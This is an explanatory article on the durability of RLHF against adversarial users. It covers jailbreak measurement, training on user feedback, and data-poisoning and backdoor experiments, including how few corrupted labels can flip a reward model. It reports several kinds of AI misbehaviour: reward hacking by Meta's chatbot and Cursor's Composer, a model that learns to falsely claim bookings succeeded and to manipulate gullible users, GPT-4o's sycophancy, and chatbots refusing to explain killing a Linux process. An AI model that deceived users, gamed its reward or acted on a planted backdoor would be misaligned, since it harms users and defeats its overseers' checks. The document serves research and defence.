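# Durability of reinforcement learning from human feedback against adversarial users

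## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and who tries to defeat it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it named RLHF as the training method behind the chatbot. Developers have since used RLHF and its descendants to make assistants useful and to teach them to decline certain requests. Some users try to defeat this training by searching for wordings that get the model to answer requests it was taught to decline. The durability of RLHF is how well the trained behaviour holds up against these users.

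### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then went on to list governors, senators and fragments of legislation. Tülu 3 405B, which had been fully trained as an assistant, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

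The classic account of how to get from one to the other comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI, started from the company's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and went through three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
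2. Reward modelling. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give any answer a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

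Training with human feedback had such a large effect that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model rests on an old formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

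P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, meaning that about 73 people in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5. During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the reward model.

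The reward model estimates what one group of people tends to like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Their reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers who were not in the training data.

The third step then maximises the following quantity, where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began:

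E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the model's answers over the training prompts. On its own, it would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The second term limits how far the model moves from its starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, and so reduces the reward by 2.3 × β. Developers choose β, and the smaller it is, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score.

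They need the brake because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident but unhelpful answers, or to repeat rare tokens that happened to score well. He also describes an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model were no longer matched by gains on the other.

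The "E" in the objective is an average over prompts that the developer picked. This matters for adversarial users because they deliberately choose prompts that are unlike the typical ones.

### How refusals enter the training

Neither formula includes a term for harm, so training makes a refusal more likely only if whoever compares the answers prefers it. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues instead prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work. Their model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when they explicitly asked it for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

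Anthropic had meanwhile been collecting two kinds of comparison from crowdworkers. In one, they chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful output (red-teaming, an authorised attack to find failures early) and chose the more harmless answer. Training on both made the model considerably safer but also evasive, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The assistant often avoided controversial questions, and one objectionable message could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

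*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels on harm with about ten written principles. A model trained only to be helpful first answered a harmful prompt, usually badly. The researchers then had it repeatedly criticise its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers to harmful prompts and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, along with human comparisons for helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness.

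Feedback from models has since become common, largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. He still expects developers to use human data, because human labels are noisy but not systematically skewed, whereas a model's labels are consistent but pass on its biases to any model trained on them. Developers also have models write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and grade answers against them. In some 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers, and then merge their skills into one model. Human preference is now one of many parts of this training, and people often use "RLHF" loosely to mean all of it.

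Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but safety is only one of the things the reward measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the factors in the reward for ChatGPT's models: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. A developer can give safety too little weight or too much. In 2023 several chat models became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way to stop a program. Simply increasing the weight on refusal would cause more of these mistaken refusals.

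### The model, the service and the weights

Lambert does not attribute the Linux episode to training alone, since what a user sees also depends on how the developer has deployed the model. A commercial assistant is a trained model inside a larger system. The developer adds standing instructions (the system prompt), runs safety classifiers that read requests and answers and block some of them, monitors traffic for signs of misuse, and ties use to accounts that it can suspend. Someone who reports having beaten "the model" may have beaten the whole system, or only the trained refusals with every other layer switched off.

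Most people use the leading models only through an app or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, on its own computers. Every attempted attack therefore goes through the developer's systems, and the developer can change the product overnight. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too flattering. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday and the next day restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can use the same methods to respond to a jailbreak.

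A person who has downloaded the weights of an openly released model faces none of this. They have no account to lose, nobody logs their failed attempts, and no classifiers run unless they choose to run them. They can also change the refusals themselves. Lambert notes that further training on a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. Further training may not even be necessary. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) cites experiments in which safety-trained models gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests once the experimenters changed the settings for picking each next token. Heavily trained assistants can be harder to change, and Lambert often prefers to start again from the pretrained model rather than try to train over-refusal out of them. But Meta and others have also published pretrained versions, which never had refusals to remove. For someone with the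 weights, a refusal is close to a default setting, and the developer can't patch a copy that has already been downloaded.

### Who attacks, and what counts as success

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Su and colleagues split a prompt into a concept, the information the user wants, and a query, the wording that asks for it. A jailbreak changes the query but keeps the concept. A model therefore has to do more than refuse the plainly worded request, since a user can ask for the same concept in any number of ways. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't have to devise a new one for each question.

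The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 10% per attempt, 65% per request with ten attempts allowed, and over 99% per request with fifty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements with low validity. A percentage deserves little weight when it is reported without the number of attempts, how the requests were chosen or who judged the answers.

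*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that their motives included curiosity, fun, concern and social credit. One participant recalled a post, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT had rewritten a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Some people start with this kind of play, which isn't an attack. Another participant challenged friends and family to get past a model's limits.

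Hobbyists also trade what they find. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities across platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *Do Anything Now* (2023) grouped shared prompts by approach and tracked the groups over time. Its "Basic" group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because vendors kept patching against it. Another group used more elaborate tactics and prompts about twice as long, but later approaches were not necessarily more effective.

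Developers pay crowdworkers and outside specialists to break models before release, and academic and security researchers attack models to publish their findings or warn about weaknesses. Other attackers want the output itself. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists misinformation, hate speech, fraud and cybercrime among the malicious uses of these models.

Skill does not separate these groups neatly. In the user study behind *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), even inexperienced participants constructed working jailbreaks, though against the chatbots of the time. The groups also supply one another with jailbreaks, since a prompt that a hobbyist posts for applause works just as well for a fraudster who copies it. The number of hostile users therefore matters less than whether anyone finds a working jailbreak and how widely it spreads.

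### What "durable" could mean

The strictest definition of durability requires that no bypass exist. A single working jailbreak shows that a model fails this standard, and Su and colleagues argue that no amount of current preference training could meet it. Under their assumptions, safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and an adversary who can freely reword the query keeps some chance of eliciting them. Their proof depends on those assumptions and covers only the trained model, without any added classifier.

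A developer could claim instead that bypasses are hard to find. That difficulty can be measured in attempts, hours of expert work, money or suspended accounts, but its effect depends on the attacker. A model that takes an evening to bypass will stop most curious users but hardly slow down a criminal group with a budget. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it without repeating the work of finding it, until the developer responds.

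Durability could also mean that the developer closes bypasses before they do harm. Under this definition, jailbreaks may be easy and frequent, provided that the developer notices them and ships a patch (any change after release that stops a known jailbreak) quickly enough. How quickly depends on what leaked. A crude story that is available for a day does little damage, but instructions for a serious weapon need to leak only once to be dangerous, and a later patch can't retrieve them. Only a developer who still controls the service can achieve this kind of durability. It can also fail when jailbreaks are very hard to find, if the one person who spends months finding one tells nobody and uses it quietly.

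## How are deployed models trained on what users say and do?

OpenAI paid contractors to compare answers for InstructGPT. Users of a released chatbot also judge its answers, for free and in far greater numbers, and developers can train on what those users click, type and accept. A developer first needs permission to use the conversation. It then filters the data, turns each reaction into a number, weighs that number against other goals, updates the model and tests it before release. Users who wanted an answer seldom rate a refusal highly, so training on their ratings can weaken the model's refusals.

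### Which conversations developers can use

OpenAI may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless users switch this off in the settings, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It doesn't train on data from business accounts or its API unless the customer opts in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans until October 8 to decide whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from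 opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic may now use chats unless the user disables the setting.

When a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google can train generative models on a user's Gemini chats, and human reviewers read some of them. When it is off, Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, according to a clause of Google's privacy notice reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Three-Year Reviewer Retention After Deletion* reports that Google may keep reviewers' copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original chats.

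Feedback is an exception to the opt-out at all three companies. OpenAI warns that it may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. When a user gives this kind of feedback to Anthropic, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using it.

Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models it uses to detect misuse, whether or not the user agreed to training. Similarly, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even when the user has switched sharing off. An attacker who has opted out may therefore still supply training examples for systems meant to detect later attackers.

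### How a reaction becomes a score

The simplest feedback to train on is a user's choice between two answers shown side by side. It has a winner and a loser, like a labeller's ranking, so a reward model can learn from it through the Bradley-Terry formula. But most user reactions are to a single answer. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another answer, so developers need a different way to score it.

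Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They preferred it to the thumbs-up partly because it better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. They took a million examples from live traffic and labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They then trained a small language model to predict the label from the answer and the conversation before it. Its output, which they call P[Love], is the estimated probability of a heart. The loss works as it does for an ordinary reward model, but on single answers instead of pairs.

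Only about one Meta AI message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share to one in ten in the training data. A label of 0 may mean that the user disliked the answer or just didn't press anything. Across ten versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score on a fixed set of prompts still correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users tend not to react warmly to them. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples behind this bias with a small safety classifier. That helped only marginally, so they left the examples in and used a separate safety reward to counteract them.

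People also give feedback by asking again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that contained feedback, such as a request for more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

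The researchers, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turned these complaints into preference pairs. A model read its original answer and the user's follow-up, then wrote a new version, which was labeled as preferred over the original. The researchers discarded the pair if a reward model scored the new version lower than the original, and then applied further quality filters. For requests without a follow-up, they had the model write 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst using a summary of what that user had liked before.

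They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the language model straight from winners and losers. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score for an answer y with

β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is its frozen copy. An answer's score rises as π becomes more likely than π₀ to give that answer, so widening the gap between the winning and losing answers' scores changes the language model itself.

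Ten human judges preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 3.1 8B in 72.6% of comparisons, and the model trained on the reward model's picks in 74.0%. Much of the benefit depended on filtering. On held-out WildChat conversations, training on unfiltered rewrites raised the win rate by 2.5 points, while training on filtered ones raised it by 23.4. What counts as an improvement therefore depends heavily on the reward model that does the filtering, as well as on the users. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but the training used answers that Llama had regenerated. Jin and colleagues tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not refusals, and they trained on a fixed set of old conversations rather than in a live service.

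Programmers give a blunter signal when they accept or ignore a piece of code. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests the user's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

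0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model scores best by showing nothing whenever the chance is below 25%. Training then makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

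Under this reward, making no suggestion carries no penalty and scores higher than making a bad one. Under P[Love], however, a refusal that earns no heart scores 0, the same as a bad answer, even when refusing was right.

### When approval and safety pull apart

Suppose a user asks for something the model should decline. Three reward models each score a refusal and a harmful answer from 0 to 1, and the developer adds up the weighted scores. The invented scores for the refusal and the harmful answer are, respectively, 0.4 and 0.6 for helpfulness, 1 and 0 for safety, and 0.1 and 0.9 for user approval. The weights, taken from Han and colleagues' experiments, are 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for approval.

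| Weight on user approval | Refusal | Harmful answer | Refusal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | −0.08 |

Training favours the harmful answer once the weight on approval passes 0.2, even though the weight on safety stays the same and the safety model scores both answers correctly. The threshold is much lower when the safety model distinguishes less clearly between the two answers. For example, if the user disguises the request so that the safety scores differ by only 0.5, the refusal leads by 0.01 with no weight on approval and trails by 0.07 at a weight of 0.1. Requests whose harm is hard to recognise are therefore the most exposed to this effect, and adversarial users deliberately write such requests.

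Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own prompts instead of adding up the scores on every prompt in this way. The safety model scored hostile prompts, and P[Love] scored prompts from live traffic. This kept P[Love] from scoring the hostile prompts, but it also meant that the safety model would not have scored a harmful request that turned up in the live traffic.

They then compared three versions of the chatbot on Meta AI's users, with at least a million prompts for each. Users sent hearts 9.7% more often with a weight of 0.1 on P[Love] than with no weight, and 28% more often with a weight of 0.3. The larger gain means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and the safety score fell at both, although the researchers write that the models improved "while maintaining helpfulness and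 safety". They also found that Love and safety were negatively correlated in general.

The aggressive version showed signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In one conversation, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

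Outsiders can't work out how companies strike this balance in the main commercial chatbots. OpenAI names the factors in its reward but not their weights. The notices from Anthropic and Google cover when the companies may train on a chat, not how much a rating counts. Han and colleagues' weights are for experimental versions, and Jain says Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the published one. A weight would also be hard to interpret without the scale of the scores, because a weight of 0.1 on scores that vary by ten points can move the total more than a weight of 0.3 on scores that vary by one point.

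### How far a model may go for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users to show what can happen when a developer optimises for approval and little else. The experiment started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers retrained the Llama model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers.

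The simulated users talked about personal problems, asked for help with bookings, wanted advice on risky actions or raised political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking tests, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and admitting the error tended to bring a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

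Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable in this way. The background text hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to identify them from such cues and treated everyone else appropriately. The effect didn't require an explicit mention of gullibility. After the training, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were often unchanged, including in the 2% case.

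The researchers tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by adding data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking tests, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

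Because the researchers built the weaknesses into their simulated users, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. They also call their set-up for advice on risky actions unrealistic. The experiment does show that safety training can fail when raters want the opposite. A user might also try to cause this on purpose. With real users, Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone and needless goodbyes, and the largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They compared kinds of use rather than kinds of user, so their results don't show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

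### Tests, release and rollback

Developers differ widely in how often they repeat this cycle. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about its first year, while Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Cursor moves this quickly because Tab's training method estimates how to improve the current model from that model's own suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to put the new version in front of users to collect new suggestions.

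By March 2026, Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, derives rewards from them, adjusts the weights and runs automated tests. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the new version. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

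Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That is plausible for code, but it doesn't apply to refusals, because someone who asks for forbidden instructions and gets them has no reason to complain and might well click thumbs-up.

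The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong despite a slower and more elaborate review. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As in the worked example, a reward can lose influence even when its own weight isn't reduced.

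Before launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their list of things to check did not explicitly include flattery. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery either. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

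The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users found that the model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the early reactions and had concluded by Sunday that the behaviour fell short of its expectations. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then restored the previous version over about a day to keep the service stable. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

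OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, and no report that the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they were the tests most likely to detect weaker refusals, but they did not cover flattery of ordinary users. OpenAI has since committed to testing for flattery before each launch and to holding back a model over problems with its behaviour, even when trial users like it.

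## Can hostile users corrupt the training data?

Hostile users could try to change a model by feeding misleading ratings or conversations into its training, which researchers call data poisoning. Unlike a jailbreak, which gets an immediate bad answer for the person who typed it, poisoning is meant to change what the model tells everyone after the next update, including people who never type anything unusual. The attacker has to wait for that update and can't be sure that the developer will use the data. A model can also change for the worse without an attacker, as GPT-4o did when it became too flattering in April 2025.

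### What happened to Tay

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users set out to make it say offensive things, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours and, two days after the launch, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

The public record doesn't establish that users poisoned Tay's training data, though people often describe the case that way. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay's understanding of speech on anonymised public data and material written by comedians. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said only that users had abused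 Tay's "commenting skills".

Many of the offensive tweets from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users who told it to repeat their words. Others, including a denial of the Holocaust, were not simply repeated. Tay may have been drawing on recent or stored messages, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the company retrained the model on hostile conversations during the 16 hours Tay was online. Tay is good evidence that users will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but weak evidence about RLHF.

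### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022, partly to learn from the conversations, and its researchers expected some users to be hostile. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter those users out. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users who each contributed about ten. With only honest users, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

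The researchers then compared each user's labels with the predictions of a classifier trained without those labels. Removing individual labels that disagreed with the prediction cut the error to 19%. Also discarding all labels from users who disagreed too often cut it to 12%. Even if the researchers had known exactly which labels were wrong, the error would have been 8%, because removing those labels would have left less data to learn from.

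No filter reduced the error caused by "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. The error was 21% without a filter, and one filter raised it to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages. An attacker who wanted to weaken a model's refusals could do much the same by making only disguised harmful requests and approving of every answer.

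In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) retrained BlenderBot 3 on real conversations and feedback. About 30% of users had conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, using a cutoff they call relatively arbitrary. Crowdworkers rechecked a sample of the users' ratings. Of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, they judged 45.8% to be good. The figure was 44% in ordinary conversations and 50% in adversarial ones, so much of the disagreement probably reflects carelessness or taste rather than sabotage. The researchers trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' judgements and the users' feedback combined. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, so a developer can learn from a partly hostile public if it also pays people it trusts to check the feedback.

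### Poisoning experiments

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines a malicious labeller rather than an ordinary user. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes the model give harmful answers to any request, without otherwise changing its behaviour. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by corrupting part of Anthropic's public set of harmlessness comparisons and training versions of Meta's Llama 2 on it. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters.

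| Comparisons corrupted | Reward model prefers the safer answer when the secret word is present | Secret word unlocks the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | No |
| 1% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 27% | Yes |

Corrupting just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than the safe one. The chat model changed only when about 2,100 comparisons, or 5%, were corrupted, although 3% was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic or when the model went through the reinforcement learning data twice. Larger models were no more resistant. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists a few bad labels because it already has to cope with honest labellers who disagree.

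The researchers say 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Even that figure assumes that the developer doesn't check the labels and reuses the same prompts for both the reward model and reinforcement learning.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) limited their attacker to what a chatbot's users can do, which is choose prompts and rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker couldn't write the answers, so it first had to get the model to produce the unwanted content. The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them corrupted. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In a similar test with fake financial news, the success rate was 73% with 100 corrupted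 examples among 10,000 clean ones and 34% with no corrupted examples.

These were forced choices between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the planted claims mostly disappeared, appearing in only 16% of answers even with half of 10,000 examples corrupted. With the original 10% corrupted, however, 60% of the model's code solutions contained the planted security flaw. Hillel and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it something new. If so, corrupting refusals may be more like planting the security flaw than planting claims about the invented animal, because a safety-trained model can often still produce the harmful answer, but they did not test this.

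They also tried DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for forced choices and 5% for open questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap when 10% of DPO pairs were corrupted. The model learned to assign a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers, but this carried over only partly to what it wrote on new prompts. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success in models that handle both images and text, with only 2% of pairs corrupted. However, its attacker crafted many preference pairs and used the model's own parameters to select the most effective ones, which a user who can only rate responses thumbs up or down can't do.

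### When a few bad labels matter

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why a reward model may ignore a few bad labels on one topic and not on another. If a share p of the labels favours refusing, the reward model fits them best when the refusal's score exceeds the harmful answer's by

ln(p / (1 − p))

In an invented example, honest raters prefer the refusal to the harmful answer 90% of the time, which gives the refusal a lead of 2.20 in log-odds. On a common topic with 10,000 honest comparisons, adding 100 hostile ones reduces the lead only to 2.10. On a rare topic with 50 honest comparisons, the same 100 reduce the refusal's share of preferences to 30% and its lead to −0.85, so the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. A real reward model also learns from related topics, which could weaken the attack or spread it.

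The experiments disagree about whether the share or the number of bad labels matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that the share mattered more than how many corrupted prompts the model saw during reinforcement learning. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the absolute number. They suggest that the corrupted examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback does little to cancel them because it is mostly about other things. The results may differ because the attacks had different goals. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had to work on every harmful request, while Hillel and colleagues tested false claims about a single company or animal, a topic on which almost no other users may give feedback. If Hillel and colleagues are right about narrow claims, a large user base offers less protection than it seems to.

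Coordination makes it easier to swamp a rare topic, because a hundred ratings from fifty accounts look like fifty people who agree. Frequent updates can also help the attacker, because each batch is smaller. A thousand hostile ratings are 0.1% of a batch of a million, but 10% of a batch of 10,000. A small batch may change the model less, but the attacker soon learns whether the attempt worked and can adjust the next one. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to train in successive large batches, while Cursor can update Composer about every five hours.

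### What the defences cost

Hostile training data was a problem for spam filters long before chatbots. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a learning spam filter useless in the laboratory by controlling 1% of its training messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how Google protects its filters and recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. For a chatbot, this would also discard feedback from its most active honest users, who may be among the few people rating specialised answers. Bursztein acknowledges that limits per account or internet address also create a market for fake ones. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker needs only 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings.

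Agreement checks, like those of Ju and colleagues, remove ratings that conflict with predictions based on the rest of the data. When all the users were honest, most of these filters raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6% by discarding good data. When ordinary trolls were present, the most accurate filter was right about only 54% of the examples it flagged for removal. People with unusual but sincere views are the most likely to have their ratings wrongly removed.

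A user can also distort the data with only honest ratings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates this on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The attacker votes only on prompts that suit a favoured model, such as those in a language it handles well. Each vote could be honest, so checking votes one by one wouldn't help. Honest ratings can also mislead in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude's users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably.

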